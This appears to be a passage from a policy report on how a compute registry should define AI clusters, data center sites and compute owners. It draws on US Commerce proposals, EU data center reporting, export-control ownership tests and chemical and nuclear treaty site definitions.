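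A model of 5 billion parameters trained across eight groups of chips scored an average of 69.8 on text tests, against 70.1 with standard training, and the method used about a hundredth of the bandwidth. It also worked when half the groups used a different type of Google chip and the slowest groups ran 18 percent behind the fastest. In another test, the number of groups rose from 4 to as many as 16 for parts of the run and then fell. The rules for a registry based on joint computation would therefore have to define a run's size as its maximum, its average or its size on a fixed date.

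Google's largest test had 9 billion parameters, far short of a trillion, and the experiments used about a thousand physical chips. Other evidence suggests that location still matters. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training a model with rented cloud computers, describes capacity spread across regions as no substitute for a single well-connected cluster. The model's developers moved between regions several times, to wherever machines were available. This is compatible with Google's results, because a team that rents ordinary cloud capacity may not have software designed for slow links. But the companies most likely to have that software are large developers, whose clusters are the most important for a registry to include.

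A registry limited to clusters within a single data center will therefore still include many large clusters, but it will miss some of the largest training runs. If a developer trains one model on three campuses with 40,000 H100s each, no campus reaches 10^20 16-bit operations per second, and the registry has no entry. Raising the minimum link speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second made this more likely. A developer with faster cables than it needs might still meet the link speed condition, since the US texts refer to the network's speed, not its traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the assumption that the most advanced training happens in identifiable, centralized data centers "increasingly fragile".

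A developer could also deliberately divide one run among several cloud companies so that no single part attracts attention, which Kryś and colleagues call compute structuring. Cloud companies might notice this from the amount and destination of data leaving their machines, but only if they share information, and a developer can hide the pattern by exchanging data between the parts less often.

The MIRI draft is exposed to the same tactic at a smaller scale. If slow links didn't reduce speed, a hundred separate sets of 16 H100s could reach 10^24 operations in 7.3 days, while one set would need two years. The sets would legally count as one cluster because they are networked to work together, but an inspector would see a hundred small sets, each below the threshold.

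This is why Scher and colleagues added a memory test. A set of chips also counts if it has more memory than 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes in total. The usual method of distributed training keeps a full copy of the model at each site, so a cap on memory limits the size of the model that small sites can train together. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that a memory cap might be enough to deal with distributed training. If it isn't, governments could lower the size limit, but the paper warns that this would make tracking harder and more intrusive.

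### What industry asked Commerce to change

CCIA, a trade association for computer and internet companies, told Commerce in October 2024 that quarterly filing was too frequent and asked for reports once or twice a year. Commerce had estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them with ample resources, and that the paperwork would take 5,000 hours a year across all filers. CCIA divided those hours among 15 companies and thought the result, 333 hours each, was far too low.

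The department never issued a final rule, where it would normally have answered such comments, but the proposal contains some of its reasoning. It chose quarterly reports to get timely information on a predictable schedule, and a company with nothing new could send a short notice. This is reasonable for clusters that grow quickly, because a yearly report could miss most of a cluster's construction and three extra emails take little work. It is less convincing for the detailed questions that Commerce would have sent after each notice of new activity, which companies would have had to answer within 30 days.

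CCIA also made two points about the definition itself, and both are right. It found a company's duties unclear for a cluster that the company has already reported and still operates, and it asked for consistent guidance on measuring computing power. It recommended basing that guidance on principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, but these deal with the total computation used to train a model. A cluster's maximum speed is a different quantity and would need its own rule on number formats.

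Commerce promised to keep the filings confidential, and CCIA wanted firmer guarantees, including an exemption from public records requests. Companies have good reasons to want confidentiality, because a list of the largest clusters would help competitors and hackers. But it would also prevent outsiders from noticing that one company had counted 8-bit operations and another 16-bit ones. A confidential registry therefore needs a precise rule from the start, because it can't rely on its users to find odd entries as a public registry can.

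Omaar, of the think tank Center for Data Innovation, raised a different objection in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, arguing that computing thresholds may miss models that perform well and may burden open-source projects. A registry of clusters records hardware and can't measure how well a model performs, but the objection does apply to a fixed threshold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. On that trend, a cluster of 3.7 × 10^18 operations per second, or about 3,700 H100s, could train a model in 2026 that would have needed a cluster of 10^20 operations per second in 2023.

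Both US texts expected Commerce to update the threshold. Each update would create a break in the data, as new source categories did in US greenhouse gas reporting. Keeping the old figure also causes problems, because faster chips bring more companies over 10^20 every year while the clusters that can train a given model become smaller.

### Network, operator or joint computation

The definitions so far mostly group chips by their physical network. A registry could instead add up all the chips under one operator, or all the chips that work on one computation. The table applies each grouping to the same number of chips, with a threshold of 101,000 H100s.

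| Situation | Physical network | Operator's total | Joint computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network of 120,000 chips, rented to 12 customers with separate work | 120,000 | 120,000 | 0 |
| One operator, three campuses of 40,000, one training run over slow links | 0 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| One operator, three campuses of 40,000, separate work | 0 | 120,000 | 0 |
| Three operators with 40,000 chips each, one training run over slow links | 0 | 0 | 120,000 |

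The physical network is the easiest basis to inspect, and it changes only when someone installs or removes equipment. But a definition based on it leaves out both training runs over slow links. It also reflects the most a network could do, so a reader may mistake a building full of small customers for one enormous project.

Grouping by operator makes link speeds irrelevant and removes the incentive to spread chips over several sites. But like the basin total in oil and gas reporting, it hides locations, and it treats chips that have never exchanged data as one cluster. The total also depends on who counts as the operator, which is as open to argument for chips as for boilers. A draft US rule on chip exports used a related idea, with approval depending partly on how much computing power the end user requested, according to a Bloomberg report that PYMNTS summarized. Commerce withdrew the draft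 in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026).

Defining a cluster by joint computation comes closest to capturing what governments want to know, which is who can train a powerful model. But clusters defined this way can change daily and overlap during a year. If the same 40,000 chips take part in two large runs in different months, adding up the runs counts those chips twice. The developer holds most of the facts, since an inspector who visits one campus can't see what its chips are computing or which other chips they are working with. The definition also leaves out idle capacity, including a cluster finished last week that its owner will use for training next month.

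A registry can use one basis to decide who must report and another to decide what they report. The current US rules for oil and gas use a company's total across a basin to decide whether it must report, and then require figures for each site. A compute registry could use the operator's total to decide who files, and then require an entry for each physical network with its location, chips, number format and links to other networks. This would cover the first three rows of the table and still let a reader distinguish three linked campuses from three separate ones.

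Three operators who share a run would still be missing from the registry. A separate rule in the 2023 order and the 2024 proposal could have covered them, because it required companies to report any training run of more than 10^26 operations, wherever the chips were. At half their maximum 16-bit speed, the 120,000 H100s in the last row would take about 20 days to perform that many. A shorter run would not have to be reported under either rule, and for a longer one the three operators would have to work out which of them was conducting it.

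## Defining a data center site

A cluster is a group of machines that can work together, and a site is a place. One campus can hold several clusters if its owner rents the buildings to customers whose machines never exchange data, and a cluster can span several campuses if machines at those campuses share a training run. A registry that recorded only clusters would leave inspectors without an address. Its entries would also be hard to check against outside evidence, since permits, electricity records and satellite images all describe places.

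Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a public database of large AI data centers, counts buildings as one data center if they are near each other, run AI hardware, and share a hardware owner or a facility operator. The buildings don't have to be networked. "Near" usually means less than 10 kilometers apart, but Epoch sets no fixed limit.

Researchers can settle hard cases by judgment, but a law would need firmer rules. Suppose three buildings stand in a line with 8 kilometers between neighbors. Each pair of neighbors is close enough, but the outer two, at 16 kilometers, are too far apart. The ownership condition raises the same problem. If the first two buildings share a hardware owner and the last two share a facility operator, the first and third may share neither. A registry would have to specify whether a chain of such links is enough to make all three buildings one site.

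Defining a site by distance alone would combine competitors' nearby data centers into one site. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a search in an Ohio business park for one of the sites of Meta's Prometheus data center, which also turned up sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

The site boundary can also determine which data center is the largest. Epoch ranks Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, first by IT power (the power available to servers, storage and networking), with 1,037 megawatts. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis is second, with 946. Epoch lists the company's older Colossus 1, also in Memphis, separately. If the two counted as one site, it would rank first as long as Colossus 1 had more than 91 megawatts.

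### One campus in Texas, counted five ways

At the Stargate Abilene campus in Texas, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. An example in the guide to Epoch AI's database lists the campus at 206 megawatts of IT power with two buildings running, or 103 megawatts each. The current figure is 824 megawatts, which equals eight such buildings. If cooling and other overhead add the same proportion as before, the whole campus needs about 1,150 megawatts.

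The table applies five possible definitions of a site to the campus. It assumes that the campus has eight equal buildings and, for the grid connection, that on-site gas turbines supply 300 megawatts.

| One site is | Entries | Capacity the registry would show |
|---|---|---|
| A building | 8 | 103 megawatts of IT power each |
| The whole campus | 1 | 824 megawatts of IT power |
| A grid connection | One for each connection | About 850 megawatts in total |
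| A land parcel | One for each parcel with a building on it | 824 megawatts, divided wherever the property lines fall |
| An air permit | One for each permit | The capacity of generators and turbines, with no figure for IT power |

With a threshold of 100 megawatts of IT power, the first two definitions give the same total. With a threshold of 150 megawatts, a registry would still count all 824 megawatts if it treated the campus as one site, but none if it treated each building as a separate site.

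The outline of a campus is easy to see from above. Epoch AI measured the land area of Abilene and two other campuses by tracing them on satellite images. Abilene needs more land than 450 soccer fields, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. But an owner could cheaply split a campus in two by putting a fence between the fourth and fifth buildings. Property lines are a worse way to define a site, because an owner can divide or merge parcels on paper without changing anything on the ground.

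Grid connections have the advantage that a utility meters them, but they leave out power generated on site, so a campus that ran entirely on its own turbines would have no entry. Air permits regulate pollution, so they describe the equipment that burns fuel, such as generators and turbines. Epoch uses them to estimate a campus's power, but warns that backup generators sometimes have much less capacity than the campus needs at its peak.

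Even with an agreed boundary, "capacity" could mean IT power or the larger total that includes cooling. Average consumption is a third measure, typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity. Epoch had six estimates of total power per building at Abilene, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Over eight buildings, the lowest and highest estimates differ by 408 megawatts, nearly three buildings' worth. The operator could report a much more accurate figure from its own records if the registry specified which measure to use.

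### The EU's registry of data centers

The EU already has a mandatory registry of data centers. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report their energy use, water use and other figures every year. The registry is meant for rating sustainability, but it still needs a rule for what counts as one data center.

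The regulation defines several types of data center. It takes the basic term from EU energy statistics law, which defines a data center as a structure or group of structures that houses and runs servers and related equipment. The regulation's introduction adds that data centers need separate reports whether they are in different physical locations or on the same campus. It doesn't explain how to tell one data center with several structures from a campus with several data centers.

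Suppose an operator has four neighboring buildings, each with 400 kilowatts of IT equipment. They have to report if they count as a group of structures forming one 1,600-kilowatt data center, but not if they count as a campus of four data centers, because each is below the 500-kilowatt threshold. This ambiguity matters less for AI, because 500 kilowatts supports only about 400 H100s. Nearly any building designed for large-scale training would have to report on its own, so the ambiguity would affect only the number of entries.

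The threshold uses nominal power, the figure on the equipment's label. Uptime Institute (2025), which certifies data centers, puts actual use at 40 to 60 percent of that figure, so a data center at the threshold may draw only 200 to 300 kilowatts. An operator that can't determine the nominal power of its installed equipment may report the maximum IT load the building can support. A building that can support 1,200 kilowatts but holds 600 kilowatts of servers could therefore appear in the registry at either size, although the operator must indicate which measure it used.

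In a colocation data center, customers install and manage their own machines in a building that another company runs. The reporting threshold applies to the building, and its operator files the report. If ten customers each have 60 kilowatts of equipment in one building, the total of 600 kilowatts exceeds the threshold and the operator must report. A single customer with 60 kilowatts in each of ten buildings also has 600 kilowatts, but it files nothing and no entry shows its total.

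This arrangement works fairly well for electricity, which the operator can meter. It has worked badly for computing capacity and data traffic, because the operator has to get those figures from its customers. Uptime Institute found that some customers refused to provide them, saying the law didn't require it, and that some also refused contract clauses that would have required it. The institute recommends that customers report these figures directly to the EU database, with a code that identifies the building. A compute registry should probably require the same, since the operator may know how much power a room of AI chips uses without knowing what the chips are.

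The EU registry couldn't measure AI computing well even if every customer cooperated. It uses a measure of server performance that doesn't suit servers built around graphics processors, the chips most AI developers use. Uptime Institute recommends a separate measure for these servers and warns against adding the two measures together.

### What the response rate measures

In the first round of reporting, 770 of an estimated 2,199 data centers (35 percent) filed, according to the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025). The share was 73 percent in Germany and 7 percent in Sweden, and six countries had no data centers in the analysis.

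These percentages aren't compliance rates, because the estimate of 2,199 relies heavily on a voluntary online directory and includes data centers too small to be required to report. Nobody knows how many exceed 500 kilowatts. The 770 also include about 100 data centers below that size, partly because Germany has a lower threshold of 300 kilowatts. The assessment counts 608 filers above 500 kilowatts. If half of the 2,199 were above 500 kilowatts, the compliance rate would be 55 percent, and if four-fifths were, it would be 35 percent.

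The response rate also depends on what operators and directories count as one data center. Uptime Institute found a colocation operator that had combined nine data centers in one report. The registry had the energy use of all nine but would count them as one response. If the directory listed all nine separately, eight would appear to be missing. The combined figures also hid any differences in efficiency between the buildings.

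Many of the figures were wrong in more ordinary ways. The assessment classified 76.8 percent of the reporting data centers as reliable after checking whether their figures fell within plausible ranges. Reporting data centers averaged 17,075 kilowatts of installed IT power and 15.5 million kilowatt-hours of IT energy use, which is only 905 hours at full power in a year, while the medians imply about 4,200 hours. One likely explanation is that a few operators entered their power in the wrong unit. Automatic checks can catch such mistakes, but they wouldn't reveal whether four buildings should have been one entry.

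Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) reports that confidentiality concerns compromised the second round of reporting. The regulation requires the Commission and national governments to keep figures for individual data centers confidential, but the Netherlands had published its operators' forms, and operators feared that other countries would do the same.

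A registry benefits from an identifier that stays with the same physical data center from year to year, even if its name or operator changes. The European Commission's *Frequently asked questions on the European database on data centres* (2024) suggests a format that combines a country code, a number for the operator and a number for the data center. If the building is sold, the identifier must either keep the old operator's number or change and break the series. The operator also chooses the data center's number, so the identifier preserves whatever boundary the operator drew in the first year. A registry could avoid the problem with sales by giving each building a number that contains no information about its operator.

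The boundary will matter more if the EU starts to grade data centers. A draft described in Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) would keep the 500-kilowatt threshold for mandatory reporting and introduce public labels from August 2027. One grade would depend on total energy use divided by IT energy use, ranging from A for ratios up to 1.15 to G for ratios above 1.90. Two buildings with equal IT energy use and ratios of 1.10 and 2.00 would get an A and a G if graded separately. As one data center they would have a ratio of 1.55 and a grade in between, so an operator might prefer to combine them.

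The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), an earlier draft of the same rules, would revise the definition of location and drop the data traffic figures, which some in the industry had found hard to report.

### The US pilot surveys

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) is testing questions for a national survey. In March 2026, it launched voluntary pilots in Texas, Washington state and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). It identified 196 companies and planned to ask each about at least one data center.

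In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) defines a data center facility broadly as dedicated buildings or "delineated portions" that primarily house servers and associated IT equipment, including the systems for power, cooling and networking. Part of a building can therefore be a facility, so if two companies each ran one floor of a two-story building, EIA could count two facilities in one building. "Dedicated buildings" is also plural, and the definition doesn't specify how many buildings one facility can include.

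These gaps do little harm in a pilot meant to improve the questions, and EIA doesn't treat the results as official statistics. They would matter in the mandatory survey EIA plans to develop next. A company asked about "at least one" data center can choose its best-documented building, but a company that has to report all its data centers needs to know how many it has.

### Two buildings, a private road and a distant third

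Suppose a company has two data center buildings, A and B, on opposite sides of a private road. Another company runs gas turbines beside them. The first company also has building C, 10 kilometers away on the same fiber-optic cable. Each building has 60 megawatts of IT power, and a compute registry has a threshold of 100 megawatts.

Under the US adjacency test for greenhouse gas facilities, whether buildings A and B count as one facility depends on who owns the road between them. If the company owns it, the buildings stand on continuous land and form one facility of 120 megawatts. If a neighbor owns it, private land separates them and they are two facilities of 60 megawatts each. A public road would not separate them. Building C is a separate facility in either case. The turbines are also separate, unless the two companies have a common owner or one controls the other.

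The EU connection test would apply only if computing were on its list of activities. If all three buildings train one model together, the fiber is part of the technical process and the distance doesn't matter, so they would form one installation of 180 megawatts. If they do separate work, a cable that carries ordinary traffic probably isn't enough to connect them, so they would be three installations of 60 megawatts each.

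The EU test would probably exclude the turbines too, because they only deliver electricity and have a different operator. They could still count as an installation in the carbon market because they burn fuel.

| Test | Groups of buildings | Megawatts reported |
|---|---|---|
| US adjacency, company owns the road | A + B, C | 120 |
| US adjacency, neighbor owns the road | A, B, C | 0 |
| EU connection, one training run | A + B + C | 180 |
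| EU connection, separate work | A, B, C | 0 |

The US result changes if someone sells a strip of asphalt, and the EU result can change when the company starts a different computing job. A registry could make the connection test more stable by asking whether the fiber allows a model to be trained across the buildings, regardless of what they are running when inspected. It would then have to set a minimum link speed, which is already a problem for network definitions of a cluster.

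Under the EU's data center rules, C would be separate because of its location, but A and B could count as either one group of structures or two data centers on a campus. Epoch's definition would group A and B, while C is at the edge of Epoch's 10-kilometer guideline.

### How chemical and nuclear treaties define a site

The Verification Annex of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which sets the rules for declarations and inspections, defines chemical industry facilities at three levels. A unit is the combination of equipment needed to produce, process or consume a chemical. A plant is a relatively self-contained area, structure or building that contains one or more units. A plant site is a local group of one or more plants under one operational control, together with shared infrastructure such as laboratories, warehouses and utilities.

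Because the treaty defines several layers, it can set thresholds at different levels. For most organic chemicals that it doesn't list individually, a country must declare any plant site that made more than 200 tonnes in total in the previous year. If a chemical contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, which are found in many chemical weapons, the threshold is 30 tonnes of that chemical at a single plant. A country must therefore declare a site with ten plants that each make 25 tonnes of ordinary organic chemicals. It apparently doesn't have to declare a site with two plants that each make 25 tonnes of the same phosphorus compound, because neither plant reaches 30 tonnes and the site total is below 200.

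The definition of a plant site would leave unclear whether the invented campus includes the gas turbines. It lists utilities as shared infrastructure, which suggests including the turbines, but the phrase "one operational control" suggests leaving them out.

Nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether countries divert nuclear material to weapons, began with a narrower unit. The standard agreement from the early 1970s defines a facility as a reactor, one of several kinds of plant, a separate storage installation, or any location where people customarily use more than one "effective kilogram" of nuclear material. An effective kilogram adjusts weight for the type of material, much as H100 equivalents adjust chip counts for speed. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram, and a kilogram of uranium enriched to 20 percent counts as 0.04.

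Routine inspections concentrated on agreed points within these facilities. Before 1991, Iraq did secret nuclear work at Tuwaitha, in buildings near the reactors that inspectors were visiting. The inspectors could verify the declared material without seeing what was in those buildings.

The Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which countries can adopt alongside the standard agreement, added a wider unit, the site. A site is the area the country marks out around a facility, and it must include installations in the same place that provide or use essential services, such as waste storage. The country must supply a map of the site and describe every building on it. Inspectors can request access to any place on the site, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for an inspection. The definition is weak because the country draws the boundary, although the rule on essential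 services limits what it can leave out.

### What layers would add to a compute registry

A compute registry could use the same approach, with entries for sites, buildings and clusters. A company that declared clusters in six of its eight buildings would also have to describe the other two, and an inspector with access to the whole site could check them. The inspector could also compare a building's electricity use with the chips the company declared there.

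The chemical model needs one change to fit AI clusters. A chemical unit is inside a plant, and a plant is inside a plant site, but a cluster can span more than one site. If buildings A, B and C train one model, their cluster belongs to two sites. Listing its full 180 megawatts under each would bring the total to 360. The registry can prevent this by recording capacity only for buildings and having each cluster entry list the buildings it uses. Anyone with the full data could then calculate totals by site or by cluster without double counting.

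The extra detail means more paperwork. Stargate Abilene would need at least ten entries instead of one, covering the site, eight buildings and at least one cluster. Updating them quarterly would mean at least 40 updates a year, though many could confirm that nothing had changed. To spare small operators, the registry could apply its size threshold to the whole site and require the extra detail only from sites above it, as US oil and gas reporting does with basins.

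Confidentiality is a more serious problem. The trade association CCIA already wanted firmer guarantees of secrecy for a list of clusters, and layered entries would also show which buildings work together. Removing company names wouldn't always help, because the entry for a building with only one customer would still show that customer's capacity. Uptime Institute reports that at least two very large cloud companies told colocation operators to treat all data as confidential for buildings where the cloud company was the only tenant. Inspections create similar risks, so both treaties provide for managed access, which lets the host take steps such as covering sensitive equipment while inspectors check what they came to see.

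A registry could publish the site entries and keep the building and cluster entries confidential. For the largest campuses, this would reveal little that isn't already public. Epoch lists a street address for 82 of the 96 data centers in its database and names the users, with varying confidence, for 71. The case for publishing is less clear for smaller sites. Epoch estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 percent, and says it may miss many data centers below 100 megawatts. Publishing those locations would tell the public more, but it would also expose sites that outsiders might not otherwise find.

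## Defining the owner of AI compute

A registry of clusters and sites must also name who is responsible for each entry, and for AI hardware this could often be any of several parties, such as Oracle or OpenAI at Stargate Abilene. In August 2026 Anthropic signed a $45 billion compute agreement with the cloud company Nscale, according to DCD's *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal*. Such an agreement can give a developer years of computing without making it the owner of any chips.

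### One cluster, six parties

Suppose 120,000 H100s stand in one building on one network. That is more than the 101,000 or so needed to reach the US threshold at 16-bit precision. Six parties could each be called the owner:

| Party | Connection to the chips | Files under a test of |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Owns the land and the building | Title to the site |
| Finance company | Bought the chips with borrowed money and leases them out | Title to the chips |
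| Operator | Runs the building and replaces broken machines | Physical possession, or operation of the site |
| Cloud provider | Leases the chips and controls the software that assigns work to them | Operation of the machines |
| Developer | Rents all the computing time to train a model | Use |
| Parent company | Owns the developer | Ultimate control |

Each test puts the 120,000 chips in the registry once, as long as the law covers the party that has to file. If the parent company is abroad and the law covers only domestic companies, a test of ultimate control leaves the chips out of the registry. The finance company and the cloud provider may also have parents, so that test has to specify whose parent counts.

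Shared title causes a different problem. Suppose two unrelated finance companies each own 60,000 of the chips. The registry's total then depends on what the law compares with the threshold and what it asks each owner to report:

| Compared with the threshold | Each owner reports | Chips in the registry |
|---|---|---|
| Each owner's chips | Nothing, because neither reaches it | 0 |
| The whole network | The whole network | 240,000 |
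| The whole network | Its own chips | 120,000 |

Only the last row is correct. A test based on use has the same weakness. If the cloud provider rents 10,000 chips to each of 12 developers, the registry could show nothing, or it could show 12 entries of 120,000 chips each, for a total of 1.44 million.

### What "coming into possession" covers

The 2024 US proposal, as printed in the Federal Register, applies to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a large cluster. It defines twelve terms, but not these three.

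In the six-party example, the words could cover at least three companies. The finance company acquired the chips, the cloud provider took possession of them under a lease, and the operator has them in its care. If all three filed, their entries would add up to 360,000 chips. But each could also argue that it doesn't have to file. The finance company could say that it bought only chips, which became a cluster when someone else connected them. The cloud provider could say that the operator has had the machines all along, and the operator could say that it only looks after other people's property. The developer probably wouldn't have to report the cluster, because it never holds the machines, although it would have to report a training run of more than 10^26 operations.

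The wording also makes acquiring a cluster a reportable activity, but not selling one. Suppose the finance company sells all the chips to another finance company and the machines stay where they are. The buyer must report the cluster, but the seller doesn't have to report the sale. Commerce's introduction mentions updates to earlier filings, which might have covered it. If they didn't, the seller's old entry would remain and the registry would show 240,000 chips.

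In its follow-up questions, Commerce had to ask who owned and possessed a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It could also have asked who owned the chips, but it didn't have to.

### Branches and subsidiaries

Only a "covered U.S. person" would have had to file. The proposal defines this as a US citizen or permanent resident, an entity organized under US law (including its foreign branches), or any individual located in the United States. The definition doesn't mention subsidiaries, which, unlike branches, are legally separate from their parent companies.

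| Who holds the cluster | Is the holder a covered U.S. person? |
|---|---|
| A foreign branch of a US company | Yes |
| A foreign subsidiary of a US company | No |
| A US subsidiary of a foreign company | Yes |
| A foreign company that directly owns a cluster in Texas | No |
| A US citizen who lives abroad | Yes |

The case in the second row matters most. If a US company puts 120,000 chips in a foreign subsidiary, the subsidiary has no duty to file. The US parent might have to file if it is considered to possess what its subsidiary holds, but the proposal doesn't settle this. The registry could therefore include the whole cluster or none of it, depending on how the parent's lawyers interpret "possess". The case in the fourth row is less likely to arise, since most foreign companies would probably set up a US subsidiary before building in Texas.

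The proposal also doesn't specify whether to add chips together for clusters inside the United States, such as when two US subsidiaries of one parent each buy 60,000 chips for a shared network.

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which wrote the proposal, used more explicit wording a few months later in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule limited how much of their computing power some companies could place in certain countries. In the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, it counted chips "owned by the entity and all its subsidiary and parent entities". This wording would include the foreign subsidiary but, read literally, would exclude a sister company unless the calculation started from their common parent. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*.

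### A joint venture with five equal partners

Suppose five companies each own 20 percent of a joint venture that has 150,000 H100s. If an owner must hold more than 25 percent to count, as in the UK's share test, the venture has no owner to report. The venture itself can still report the chips, but the registry won't show which companies are behind it.

The test can also change what the registry shows for each partner. Suppose company A has another 80,000 chips of its own, and the law requires any company with 101,000 or more to file.

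| How the law treats A's stake in the venture | Chips counted for A | Must A file? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it, because it isn't more than 25% | 80,000 | No |
| Counts A's 20% share | 110,000 | Yes |
| Counts the whole venture for every partner | 230,000 | Yes |

Counting only each partner's share gives the best totals, because the five shares add up to the venture's 150,000 chips. Counting the whole venture for every partner would give a total of 750,000, but that method can still be the right way to decide who must file if a regulator worries that any partner might get to use all the chips.

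A lasting agreement to vote together could put all five partners on a UK-style register. An ordinary requirement that all five approve large purchases probably wouldn't, since it gives each partner a veto without committing them to vote together.

Lowering the threshold to 10 percent would identify all five partners. Cost, the usual objection, is a much weaker one here than for a register of six million entities, because Commerce expected at most 15 filers and a venture with five corporate partners already knows who they are. Identifying the owners would take more work if the partners were investment funds with many investors.

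Ownership percentages can also misrepresent who uses the chips. If five partners each own 20 percent, one might have a contract for 70 percent of the computing time while the other four receive only a share of the profits. A registry that recorded 20 percent for each would mislead readers about who uses the computing time, even though the ownership shares were correct.

### Fifty percent, headquarters and ultimate parent

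US export law already has several tests for linking one company to another. The strictest on paper is the Affiliates Rule, which BIS published as *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (September 2025). It concerns the Entity List, a list of parties that exporters generally can't supply without a license.

Before the Affiliates Rule, restrictions on a listed company covered its branches in the same country but not its legally separate subsidiaries, unless BIS listed those too. BIS feared that listed companies would set up new companies to get around the restrictions, so the rule extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies own at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly. It adds together the stakes of different listed owners even if they have no agreement to cooperate, whereas the UK test adds stakes together only in cases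 such as joint arrangements and nominees.

The rule also applies at each step of an ownership chain, without multiplying percentages. If a listed company owns 50 percent of X and X owns 50 percent of Y, Y is restricted, although the listed company's indirect share of Y is only 25 percent. If Y owns 50 percent of Z, Z is restricted too, although the listed company's indirect share of Z is only 12.5 percent.

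The Affiliates Rule is suspended until January 10, 2027. BIS suspended it for a year in November 2025, then extended the suspension in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

A separate license requirement for advanced chips depends on where a company is headquartered. It covers companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or in a group of countries under US arms embargoes, which includes China. The requirement dates from 2023, and in May 2026 BIS confirmed that it applies to these companies' subsidiaries wherever they operate, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

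A joint venture can fall outside all of these tests. For example, the five-partner venture could have its headquarters in Japan and three Chinese partners, two of which are on the Entity List.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| More than 25% | No partner qualifies |
| At least 50% in the hands of listed companies | Not met (40%) |
| Headquarters | Japan |
| Ultimate parent | Probably none, since no partner has a majority |

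None of the tests detects that Chinese companies own 60 percent of the venture. If the third Chinese partner were added to the Entity List, the listed share would rise to 60 percent and the Affiliates Rule, if in force, would apply even though ownership had not changed.

BIS partly covers such cases by requiring exporters to investigate. Under the Affiliates Rule, a significant minority stake held by a listed company is a warning sign that the exporter must check further. An exporter that can't determine who owns a customer must resolve the doubt, find an exception or apply for a license. This puts a heavy burden on exporters, who can be liable even for an honest mistake.

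A registry's task is easier because its entries don't have to block sales. It can record each partner's percentage stake and headquarters, which would let anyone see the 60 percent and let officials apply whichever test they need.

### Customers who never hold the chips

Export controls long depended on where the hardware went. In 2009 BIS concluded that its export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that needed a license to receive chips could therefore rent the same chips in another country.

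The November 2026 rule narrows that gap. It requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the sender knows the data center will provide a significant volume of computing to the companies covered by the headquarters and ultimate-parent tests. The rule therefore covers data centers based on who their customers are, regardless of who owns the building or the machines.

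"Significant" means a total processing performance of more than 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Each H100 counts for about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 chips, less than a hundredth of what the 2024 proposal required for a cluster. The total can cover one data center or several "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This description depends on how the sites work together, much like the EU's test of technical connection. If a Chinese developer rents 400 H100s at each of two sites, the total exceeds the threshold only if the sites are linked.

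Whether to add customers together also matters. BIS's introduction refers to computing for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. If two unrelated Chinese customers each rent 500 chips in the same building, they exceed the threshold only in combination.

A data center can also come under the rule after receiving its chips, if it starts to provide significant computing to covered customers. The owner, the operator or another party making the transfer must then get a license. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days from November 19 to get one. Naming several responsible parties helps enforcement, because none of them can avoid responsibility through a contract that makes someone else the owner. It would work less well for a registry, because all of them might file, or none might because each expects another to do it.

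One exception depends on how the chips are used, and another on the company's nationality. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, don't need the new license, so identical chips can be exempt or restricted depending on what they compute. The rule also adds a license requirement for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent if certain reports are made. Two neighboring data centers in Malaysia with the same equipment can therefore have different obligations if only one belongs to a company with a US headquarters or ultimate parent.

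### The case for the operator and the case for the chip owner

The main argument for requiring the operator to file, as the EU ETS does, is that the operator can count the machines, read the electricity meter and let an inspector in. The operator's entry also stays the same when one finance company sells the chips to another, or when the owner borrows against them.

A registry needs to define "operator" carefully, because the company that runs the building may know little about its customers' machines, as the EU's data center reporting showed. In the six-party example, the cloud provider is better placed to report the number format and network links, while the company that runs the building knows the power use. A registry could define the operator as the party that decides which machines connect to the network and what work they receive, and require the other parties to supply any figures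 the operator lacks.

The strongest argument for using the chip owner is that a chip normally has one legal owner at a time, with an invoice to prove it. Chips in a warehouse also have an owner, even though they have no operator yet. BIS preferred the owner for one purpose, data center authorizations under the AI Diffusion Rule, which it wanted to come from the party with "ownership of the advanced compute".

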